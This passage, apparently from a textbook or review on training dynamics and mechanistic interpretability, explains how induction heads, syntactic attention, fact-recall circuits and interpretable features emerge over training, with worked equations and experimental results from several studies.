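Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the order in which the parts of an induction head form. Their network has two attention layers and a linear output layer. It receives N pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so the network cannot memorise the pairs.

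They proved that if all the weights start at zero and each step uses the whole data distribution, training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β controls how strongly the final item attends to positions that have retrieved the same item.
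- γ controls how strongly the output copies what the second layer retrieves.

Together these form an induction circuit. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, learning followed almost the same course and was slightly faster.

The equations are short if all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the final item comes from the last pair, and no position attends to itself. There are 2N − 1 positions before the last label, and one of them holds its item. The label gives that item a share of its attention equal to

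r = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

Only this label has retrieved the item that the network has to look up. In the second layer, it therefore receives the share

s = e^(βr) / (e^(βr) + 2N − 1)

and the other 2N − 1 positions divide the rest equally. The output is γ times the resulting mixture, so the squared error is

L = (1 − γs)² + γ²(1 − s)²/(2N − 1)

The first term measures how far the output is from containing the right label at full strength, and the second measures the unwanted vectors mixed in with it. Gradient flow gives

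dγ/dt = 2s(1 − γs) − 2γ(1 − s)²/(2N − 1)

dβ/dt = G·r·s(1 − s)

dα/dt = G·β·r(1 − r)·s(1 − s)

where G = 2γ(1 − γs) + 2γ²(1 − s)/(2N − 1) is the rate at which the loss falls as s rises.

When all three numbers are zero, G is zero too, so neither β nor α has a gradient. Attending to the right label doesn't help until the output depends on what attention retrieves. But γ has a gradient of 1/N, because even uniform attention returns an average that includes the right label. So γ grows first, approaching 1 in a time proportional to N.

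β now has a gradient, but it is only about 1/(2N²), because an untrained first layer gives the correct item a share of 1/(2N − 1) and so leaves the second layer very little to match. The gradient on α is even smaller, because it contains β as a factor. Dividing the last two equations gives dα/dβ = β(1 − r), so α is at first close to β²/2. As in the two-weight network, α and β accelerate each other. As α grows, it raises r and makes β grow faster, which in turn makes α grow faster.

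The table follows the equations numerically for N = 10.

| Event | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches 1/2 | 7 | 0.96 |
| β reaches 1/2 | about 104 | 0.95 |
| α reaches 1/2 | about 180 | 0.94 |
| Loss has halved | about 246 | 0.50 |

Muşat and colleagues count each part of the induction circuit as emerged when it reaches 1/2. By that definition, the circuit is complete at time 180, when the loss has hardly changed. The loss then drops from 0.93 at about time 218 to 0.50 at about time 246. Weights that grow continuously can therefore produce a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

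They also proved that the total time grows as N². In a similar recall task, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured a plateau length of

0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau about 4.8 times as long, somewhat more than the factor of four in the theory. Doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The three-number model does not capture the vocabulary effect because it has no fixed vocabulary.

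Earlier derivations by Bietti and colleagues and by Nichani and colleagues used training procedures that update the parts in stages. Here all three parts train together, and their gradients determine the order in which they learn. But the derivation starts from exactly zero and tracks only three numbers, so it does not predict when a real language model will form the circuit.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues tested how the parts depend on one another. They trained transformers on synthetic data while "clamping" parts of the computation, fixing chosen activations throughout training so that one part worked from the start and they could watch the others develop. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the abrupt change. These experiments don't rely on the equations above, and they support the general explanation that learning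 starts slowly because the parts depend on one another.

### Competition between possible circuits

A transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer can build the same circuit in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) varied two of the initial weights and recorded which circuit formed. Near certain boundaries, small changes in these weights changed which one formed.

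Which circuit won depended on interactions between the circuits as well as on how large each circuit's own parts were at the start. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 can share a previous-token head in layer 1, so they help each other to some extent. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses layer 2 differently and competes with both. A large initial weight in one circuit can therefore help another by suppressing a circuit that competes with both. As with the frequencies in modular addition, the random starting weights affect which components the trained model uses. Here, though, the three circuits solve the task in essentially the same way.

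### Data that favour learning from context

A model can also predict the next token from associations stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. For example, it might always favour "Turing" after "Alan". This fails in a document about the mathematician Alan Baker, where the right continuation, "Baker", is in the context.

Chan and colleagues (2022) found that the balance between in-context learning and learning stored in the weights depends on the training data. In-context learning emerged best when the data had three properties that natural language also has: many rare classes, variation within classes, and "bursty" sequences, in which a class appears several times or not at all. Without these properties, it appeared much later or never.

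In their 2026 paper, Musat and colleagues derived why such data help. They trained a two-layer transformer on pairs of tokens. Some tokens were so rare that none occurred twice, while each common token had a usual partner that the network could memorise. Memorising the partners takes a single change to the output weights, so the network did this first. The memorised answers then removed most of the error that would otherwise have driven the induction circuit to form. Once memorisation is complete, the gradient on the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

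f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

of what it would otherwise be. Here f_r is the share of queries that use rare tokens, and f_v is the share of common tokens' queries whose right answer differs from the usual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.19, so the circuit gets about a fifth of the gradient. If both are zero, it gets almost none.

Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, each copy provides the same evidence, so the gradient on the induction circuit is about b times as large. Both results assume a simplified transformer with fixed value weights, and the first also assumes a large vocabulary. They explain the direction of Chan and colleagues' findings better than their exact size.

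The same competition occurs in the networks that ignored vehicles when digits were enough to classify the images. Here, though, the rare tokens leave some error that the easier solution cannot remove.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied both natural and synthetic text. They report that an equation containing only batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of different sizes change during the same window of training.

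Aoyama and colleagues found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. These two quantities give an approximate boundary between data that produces the heads and data that doesn't. Frequent, reliable local repetition was enough for the heads to form, while other properties, such as the overall distribution of token frequencies, mattered mainly near the boundary. Reliable pairs don't necessarily favour memorisation, because a pair can be consistent within one document and differ between documents, as with "Alan Turing" and "Alan Baker". Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed when the heads formed by removing or repeating influential training examples.

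### When in-context learning fades

In-context learning can emerge and then disappear during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using synthetic data in which a network could predict each label either from the context or from what it had memorised. The networks first learned to use the context, then gradually came to rely on labels memorised in their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve alone would not have revealed the change.

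Once the model can answer nearly every query from memorised labels, the induction circuit receives little gradient to maintain it. This only partly explains why the circuit weakens, because a circuit with no gradient would stay as it was unless something else weakened it.

Singh and colleagues found that penalizing large weights could make in-context learning last longer, which is evidence against weight decay as the reason it fades. The efficiency argument from modular addition may explain this result, if one general copying circuit needs smaller weights than storing a label for every class.

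*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh et al., 2025) later found that in-context learning eventually gave way to a hybrid strategy rather than pure memorisation. The hybrid used stored associations but still depended on the context, and it competed with in-context learning while sharing some of its subcircuits. Training can therefore weaken in-context learning by reusing its components for something else. These experiments used small networks and data built so that both strategies would work. A complete loss of in-context learning is less likely in models trained on ordinary text, which keeps supplying new names and phrases that they cannot have memorised.

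Individual heads can also change from one kind of in-context learning to another. A function vector head produces a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as translating words into French. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that many of these heads were induction heads earlier in training. Removing function vector heads hurt performance on few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

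This result seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues' because the two papers measure different things. Olsson and colleagues' score covers any way that earlier text makes later text easier to predict, including literal repetition, while Yin and Steinhardt tested whether a model can infer a task from examples. Induction heads could account for much of the prediction score and still contribute little to inferring tasks in a large model. Some heads copy before they switch to inferring tasks, so learning to copy may help a model learn to infer tasks, but the switch does not prove that copying is necessary.

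### Attention to grammar

Masked language models, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of their attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for instance by attending from a verb to its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that this syntactic attention structure formed during a brief window of training, together with a steep drop in the loss. The models' grammatical abilities improved afterwards.

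To test whether attention between grammatically related words caused the improvement in grammatical abilities, researchers added a term to the loss that discouraged this attention. Models trained with this penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence of causation than the attention pattern appearing before the abilities, because a shared cause could have produced both in that order.

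Suppressing the pattern only briefly, early in training, instead produced a better final model than normal training did. Chen and colleagues concluded that syntactic attention competes with other useful strategies during training. A circuit can thus be necessary for one ability and still harm the model as a whole if it develops too early. Ordinary training also does not necessarily build circuits in the best order.

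### Circuits for recalling facts

To complete "Anna Keller was born in", a model must have stored the association between the name and the city, and it must bring information about the name to the position where it predicts the city. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) studies how this ability develops by training models on synthetic biographies of invented people.

The models learned facts about people in three phases. They first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Their performance then plateaued at about the level a model could reach without knowing anything about particular people. The attention circuits that support recall formed during this plateau. The models learned which facts belonged to whom only after the plateau ended.

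The likely reason is similar to the one for induction heads. Attending to the name helps little until the model has stored facts about it, and those facts are hard to store until information about the name reaches the right position. An induction head copies the answer from the context, while a recall circuit uses the context to look it up in the weights.

The data distribution also affected the plateau, which was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Repeated examples of a few people can help build the attention circuit, which the model can then use for everyone else. This suggests a trade-off, because the model has fewer chances to learn facts about the people who appear less often.

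### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Even after a circuit has formed, the heads that carry it out can change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They report that abilities and the types of head that support them appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Particular heads later gained or lost their roles, but the overall algorithm remained the same.

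*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared three models, each with about one billion active weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, while the other two use all of theirs. Xu ran checkpoints of each model on 2,000 random sequences that contained a repeated token. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

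Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. The table shows the first checkpoint at which each model reached the milestone.

| Model | Training text | Three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 6 billion tokens | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | DCLM | 20 billion | 419 billion |

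Induction heads and attention sinks form at different stages of training. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between consecutive checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, which was trained on the same collection of text, the share rose gradually. No head in the first two layers became a sink in any model. The checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when induction heads and sinks formed, and OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained induction heads.

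The heads' outputs changed earlier. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's output used across the test sequences. For the strongest induction head in Pythia, this number rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, but the head did not pass the test for induction until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. The number also rises in heads that become sinks, so a rise indicates that a head is specialising but not what it will do.

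The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared early in all three models, but the set of induction heads kept changing. Of the heads that passed the test either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMo, heads only joined the set, while in Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads also left it. One head in OLMoE fell from 165 times the typical attention to 3 times.

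Xu then switched off the heads that had stopped attending like induction heads. In Pythia, switching them off when the circuit formed reduced accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but doing so at the end of training, when they had become attention sinks, made almost no difference.

Two of the strongest early heads in OLMoE had become duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its previous occurrence. Switching off one of them at the end of training still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that the full model was right only about 4–5% of the time. Another head had always detected duplicates and never passed the induction test, but removing it reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. The induction test can therefore miss heads that the circuit needs.

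Xu compared these losses with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, so the losses are unlikely to be due to chance. But each model was trained only once, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads. Another run might replace different heads, or fewer. The results agree with Tigges and colleagues' finding that an ability can outlast the heads that first provided it, so a list of heads from one checkpoint may not describe the circuit later in training.

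## Human concepts traced through training

Researchers can identify an induction head with a rule that a program can check. Most of what a network represents has no such rule, so they describe it with human concepts such as "lamp", "wheel" or "plural noun". Much of the early work of this kind was on image networks.

### Object detectors without object labels

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a convolutional network that sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Its 2.4 million training photographs had no object labels. The researchers took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed one object at a time, always the one that least affected the score for the correct scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplest bedroom images that the network still recognised, and the wall in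 28%.

To find out what individual units responded to, researchers covered small patches of each image in about 5,000 positions and recorded how each unit's activity changed. Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly, named what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps.

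The number of units devoted to an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which that object was the most informative clue, but at only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in photographs. This hints at how training works, because it fits the theories in which a feature grows in proportion to its correlation with the targets.

Later measurements found a weaker link between units and concepts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested how well the filters in an object-detection network detected 105 annotated object parts. They corrected the position and size of each detection and searched for the best combination of filters for each part. Even with these adjustments, only 34 of the 105 parts had a reasonable detector, mostly large or distinctive ones such as torsos, heads and wheels.

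They also asked people to judge what each filter responded to. For an average object class, 7% of filters matched a part, about 10% matched something else, such as a colour, and most matched nothing consistent. But recognising a class depended mostly on about nine filters, and 40% of those matched a part. Researchers who mainly inspect influential filters can therefore overestimate how much of a network is interpretable.

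### Concept vectors

A network can also represent a concept as a direction across many units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a test for this, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A researcher chooses a concept after training and collects examples of it, such as pictures of stripes. The test then has three steps:

- Train a linear classifier to separate a hidden layer's activity on the examples from its activity on random images. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples.
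- For each image of a class, such as zebras, compute the directional derivative S = ∇g(h)·v. Here h is the layer's activity and g(h) is the network's score for the class. S measures how fast the score would rise if the activity moved towards the concept.
- Report the share of the class's images for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two units, the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score is g = 3h₁ − h₂². The gradient is (3, −2h₂), so the slope along v is S = 1.8 − 1.6h₂. For four zebra photographs with h₂ equal to 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, S is 1.4, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6. Three of the four slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A slope of 0.2 counts as much as one of 1.4, so the TCAV score measures how consistently the concept raises the output, not by how much. Arbitrary directions can also score well, so researchers compare the result with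 the scores of vectors trained on random sets of images.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts TCAV with saliency maps, which attribute a prediction to individual pixels. A saliency map can highlight a face in a photograph classified as "doctor", but it cannot show whether the concept "woman" affected the score.

Like the family-tree analysis, most of this work describes a trained network but doesn't by itself explain how training produced it. A score of 0.75 for stripes would be the same whether the network learned stripes before or after the outline of a horse. Researchers could repeat the test at every checkpoint with the same example images, but they would learn only about concepts they had already thought to test.

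### Matching features between checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of concepts. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ) and x̂ = f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + constant

Training lowers the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. Researchers then label feature i by reading the texts on which fᵢ is largest. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units, because networks seem to store more features than they have units by using overlapping directions.

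Directions found at different checkpoints don't automatically correspond, because the numbering of the dictionary is arbitrary and the directions turn as the weights change. Suppose plural nouns produce activity along (1, 0) at step 1,000 and along (0, 1) at step 10,000. The cosine between the two directions is zero, as if they were unrelated, even though they respond to the same words.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this problem with a crosscoder, a single autoencoder for all the checkpoints. It reads the activity aᶿ(x) that the same token produces at every checkpoint θ, computes one shared list of feature activations, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activity with a separate set of directions:

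f(x) = σ(Σ_θ Eᶿ·aᶿ(x) + b) and âᶿ(x) = Dᶿ·f(x) + bᶿ

where σ sets weak activations to zero. The crosscoder thus matches features by when they are active instead of by where they point. Its penalty grows with fᵢ(x) times the length of the feature's direction at each checkpoint, so the length shrinks towards zero wherever the feature doesn't help to rebuild the activity. If the plural feature has the directions (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) at three checkpoints, it is absent at the first, has half its final strength at the second, and has turned by 90 degrees at the third.

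Ge and colleagues tested whether length measures a feature's presence by training linear classifiers to detect from each checkpoint's activity whether a feature was active. The classifiers' error correlated with length at −0.867 on average. The main study covered a middle layer of two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, at 32 of their 154 public checkpoints.

Another method uses less compute by carrying a single sparse autoencoder from one checkpoint to the next. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then continued training it on each later checkpoint in turn. Each feature tends to keep its number, and the later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training. Xu and colleagues justify the method by proving that one small training step can change a layer's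 activity only slightly. But checkpoints may be a thousand steps apart, and the bound grows with every step, so the proof does not guarantee that a feature keeps its identity.

The two methods can also represent the same change differently. If a feature first responds only to "century" and later to any period of time, a continued autoencoder can track the change under a single feature index. A crosscoder has only one activation pattern per feature, so it would tend to show one feature fading and another appearing.

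### From tokens to concepts

Xu and colleagues distinguished token-level features, which respond mainly to one token, such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature was active on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In Pythia-410M, token-level features were present before training began, while concept-level features formed gradually.

They measured this by taking the 25 tokens in context that activated a feature most at the final checkpoint and computing

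M(t) = average similarity among these tokens' activity at step t − average similarity among random tokens

M was usually high from the start for token-level features, but for concept-level features it started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. Some rise is expected because the tokens were chosen for being similar at the end of training, but this would not explain why the two kinds of feature differ.

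Features can exist before training because a random network responds to the same token in a similar way each time, which lets an autoencoder pick the token out. Ge and colleagues also found features that existed from the start, especially in the first two layers. These features dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly decayed.

Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after less than 1% of training. The loss had fallen substantially by then, so the early bigram stage seems to require few of the features a crosscoder detects.

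In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens starts to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context. This order fits the structure of the induction circuit, but most of the induction features appeared later than the induction heads, which Pythia 1B had by about step 3,000. Ge and colleagues required an induction feature to stay inactive the first time the pair occurs, which is a narrower test, so the late features may reflect refinements of a circuit that already worked.

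Features that peaked later in training tended to be more complex, but the trend was modest. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and these ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which each feature peaked. Complexity therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, labelled 100 features by hand at each of six checkpoints of a model with 1.8 billion weights. Uninterpretable features became steadily rarer, token-level features increased first, and concept-level features increased later. Xu and colleagues had found token-level features at the start of training, but they studied layer 4 of their model, while *How LLMs Learn* studied layer 12 of 24. Ge and colleagues found that most of the features present from the start were in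 layers close to the input, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the difference.

The same order appears in grammar. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for features that help Pythia-1B make verbs agree with their subjects. After 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for the word fragment "-ans" and for the noun "woman". After 4 billion, one detected plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By the end of training, at 286 billion, another responded to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Accuracy had reached about 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features kept changing long afterwards.

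This order is not necessarily the reverse of the one in linear networks, which separate animals from plants before they separate a canary from a salmon. Those networks receive each item's identity as input, much as a language model receives each token's identity, and both have to learn which items belong together.

### Separate languages before shared ones

Bilingual models make it easier to distinguish features that respond to concepts from features that respond to tokens, because a feature that responds to the same idea in two languages cannot depend on one spelling. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied English–Japanese models with 150 million to 3.7 billion weights. They trained a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, so their results show how the population of features changed but do not track individual features.

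They called a feature English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations came from that language, and mixed otherwise. They also measured whether the tokens that activate a feature have related meanings:

monosemanticity = 1 − (entropy over groups of similar tokens) / (entropy over tokens)

Suppose "dog" causes 50% of a feature's activations, "cat" 40% and "hat" 10%. The entropy over tokens is 0.94. If "dog" and "cat" form one group, the entropy over groups is 0.33, and the feature scores 0.66. If all three words had unrelated meanings, it would score 0.

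In a middle layer of the largest model, the features went through three stages:

| Training tokens | Mixed features | Monosemanticity | Typical feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 million | Most | Low | Unrelated tokens from both languages |
| 400 million to 4 billion | Share falls sharply | Rises | "give", "gave" and "given" |
| Over 4 billion | Share rises again | Stays high | "assign" and its Japanese equivalent |

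The share of mixed features is high both before the model has learned much and after it has connected the languages, so the share alone would be misleading. The late increase was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models.

Bayazit and colleagues found a similar pattern in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens, it had a main-verb detector that worked only in English. Later it had features that worked across languages, such as one for words meaning "boss". They also compared pairs of languages, counting how many of the ten most important features for verb agreement they shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its initial level by 341 billion.

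Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share concerned punctuation or parentheses. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, so a shared feature may be less useful for Hindi. The trend towards shared concepts therefore depends partly on how similar the languages are.

### Features that keep their meaning but turn

Ge and colleagues found that most features turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled their directions just after that step.

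Most features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 came before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66%, so this suggests that most features lasted for nearly all of the training that remained after they formed.

Xu and colleagues also found that directions often kept drifting after a feature's meaning had settled, and became fully stable only late in training. A direction can drift without changing the output because later layers can adjust at the same time. For example, if the plural feature turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the weights that read it turn the same way, their product is still 1. In a linear network, gradient flow would not move along such a flat direction, so the drift probably has another cause, such as noise or the need to make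 room for new features. A change in a feature's direction therefore does not by itself show that the decision process has changed.

### Testing a label against a decision

All these timelines rely on labels, and researchers usually label a feature by looking at the few inputs that activate it most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such examples encourage three assumptions: that the examples represent the unit's behaviour in general, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is representative of the network. Each of these can be false. They describe a unit that responds to random noise. The images that activate it most strongly look like television static, but a search for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square.

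They propose turning a label into a hypothesis that could fail. If a feature really detects plural subjects, it should be active on plural subjects in new sentences and inactive on plural objects. Switching it off should reduce the probability of "are" after "the teachers" more than switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength does. Listing convincing examples doesn't test any of these predictions. Even careful labels can be imprecise. Bayazit and colleagues describe one feature in Pythia-1B as detecting "man", often as a singular noun but sometimes in "manned aircraft".

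The features an autoencoder finds may also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. They conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a layer's activity but doesn't list the features the model truly uses.

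This is a serious problem for anyone who trains separate autoencoders on two checkpoints and concludes that the model lost a feature because the later autoencoder lacks it. It matters less when researchers compare whole populations of features, as Inaba and colleagues did. Crosscoders and continued autoencoders keep features aligned within one run, but another run might divide the same activity into different features. Bayazit and colleagues showed that crosscoders with three different seeds reconstructed the activity well, but this doesn't show that they found the same features.

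In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the network's activity and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns.

The unstable features still captured some real structure. For example, one run might divide a plane into the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions don't closely match across runs, but both pairs span the same plane. Findings about strong, stable features should therefore be more reliable than counts of rare token-level features.

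Ablation, which means switching off part of a network and measuring the effect, tests more directly whether a feature matters to a decision. Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", paired with versions in which the subject's number was changed. They scored each feature by

(activity in the original − activity in the altered sentence) × (slope of the right answer's advantage with respect to the feature)

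If a feature's activity falls from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.4, its score is 0.8. The score is only a linear estimate, so the researchers tested it by removing the top features and, separately, all the others. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the 98,304 features destroyed the model's performance, and keeping only those few recovered it. Among the useful features, detectors for plural nouns appeared first, followed by detectors for phrases such as "near the desk" that separate a subject from its verb. Different features contributed most at different points in training.

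Bayazit and colleagues compared the effect of removing each feature at three checkpoints. They divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three. For the "woman" feature, the shares were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so it mattered least at 4 billion tokens. The shares do not measure how large the effects were. They also estimated the effects from gradients, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a causal relationship.

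Inaba and colleagues added features instead of removing them. They ran the finished 3.7-billion-weight model on a text, extracted the contribution of 5,000 features of one type, and added a tenth of it to the same layer of a checkpoint saved after about 40 billion tokens of training. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Features added | English perplexity | Japanese perplexity |
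|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 |

The features labeled bilingual helped most in both languages, which supports the label, although the improvement was only about 2%. The finished model had to process the text first, so the experiment shows that these features carry useful information, but it doesn't show that the younger model improved later because it acquired them.

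Ablation has a similar limit. It can show that the model relies on a plural detector at a given checkpoint, but not that the detector had to form before the model could learn to handle longer phrases. To test that, researchers would have to prevent the detector from forming during training, as Chen and colleagues did with attention between grammatically related words.

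## Interactions between parts of the input during training

Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and various co-authors study a network's decisions through its inputs and outputs rather than through labels for hidden features. Such labels depend on which features a method finds and how people name them. The researchers hide parts of an input, record how the output changes, and describe the decision as a sum of effects, one for each combination of parts. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog's nose, tongue and cheek, which together form a snout. This combination adds to the score for "dog" only while all three parts are visible.

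### AND and OR effects

Let v(T) be the output when only the parts in the set T are visible and a neutral filler value replaces the others. For a classifier, v is usually the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it. The AND effect of a combination S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|)·v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S|, the number of parts in S, is the order of the combination. Game theorists know this quantity as the Harsanyi dividend. According to *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), it measures what the parts add by working together, beyond what they contribute alone or in smaller groups.

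Suppose an input has two parts, and the output is 0 with neither visible, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second and 3 with both. The first part has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1 and the second has an effect of 0 − 0 = 0. Their joint effect is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. Each output is the sum of the effects of all the visible combinations, so with both parts visible it is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

AND effects take more terms than necessary when either part of the input would be enough on its own. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review with the words "disappointing" and "uninspiring". If either word raises the score for "negative" from 0 to 1 and both together leave it at 1, describing the scores takes three AND effects, which are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR effect of 1, which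 applies when at least one of the words is visible, describes the same scores.

The method therefore splits the output into two components, v = v_and + v_or. The formula above gives the AND effects from the first component. The OR effects come from the second:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|)·v_or(N∖T), summed over every subset T of S

where N∖T contains all the parts except those in T. Many splits are possible, and the method chooses the one that minimises the total absolute size of the effects.

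### Two phases of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues computed these effects at different epochs of training. They trained LeNet, AlexNet and three VGG networks to classify images from MNIST, CIFAR10, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. They also trained two small BERT models to classify sentence sentiment and DGCNN to classify three-dimensional shapes. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on most of these combinations of network and dataset.

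For most images, the researchers divided an early layer's activity into an 8 × 8 grid, chose ten patches at random from the central 6 × 6 region, and hid patches by setting them to zero. For text they used ten words, and for shapes ten clusters of points. Each part can be visible or hidden, so ten parts give 1,024 versions of each input. Ren and colleagues call an effect salient if its size is at least 3% of the average difference between the output with all ten parts visible and the output with all ten hidden.

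The networks all followed a similar course:

- Before training, most of the total strength was in combinations of medium size.
- In the first phase, the medium and large combinations faded, and small ones came to dominate.
- In the second phase, the networks added combinations of gradually increasing size.

Much of the initial pattern arises because there are more medium-sized sets than small or large ones. Ten parts, for example, form 10 single-part sets, 252 sets of five and 10 sets of nine. If every effect in a random network is noise of about the same size, the medium sets have the largest total. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved this assuming that the effects follow identical Gaussian distributions.

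The removal of these combinations in the first phase is harder to interpret because the threshold for a salient effect rises as the outputs spread out. An effect of 0.01 is salient when the average difference is 0.1, but not when it is 10. Some of the initial effects could therefore stop counting as salient without shrinking. Ren and colleagues also divide the strengths by their average over all sizes, so the strengths are relative.

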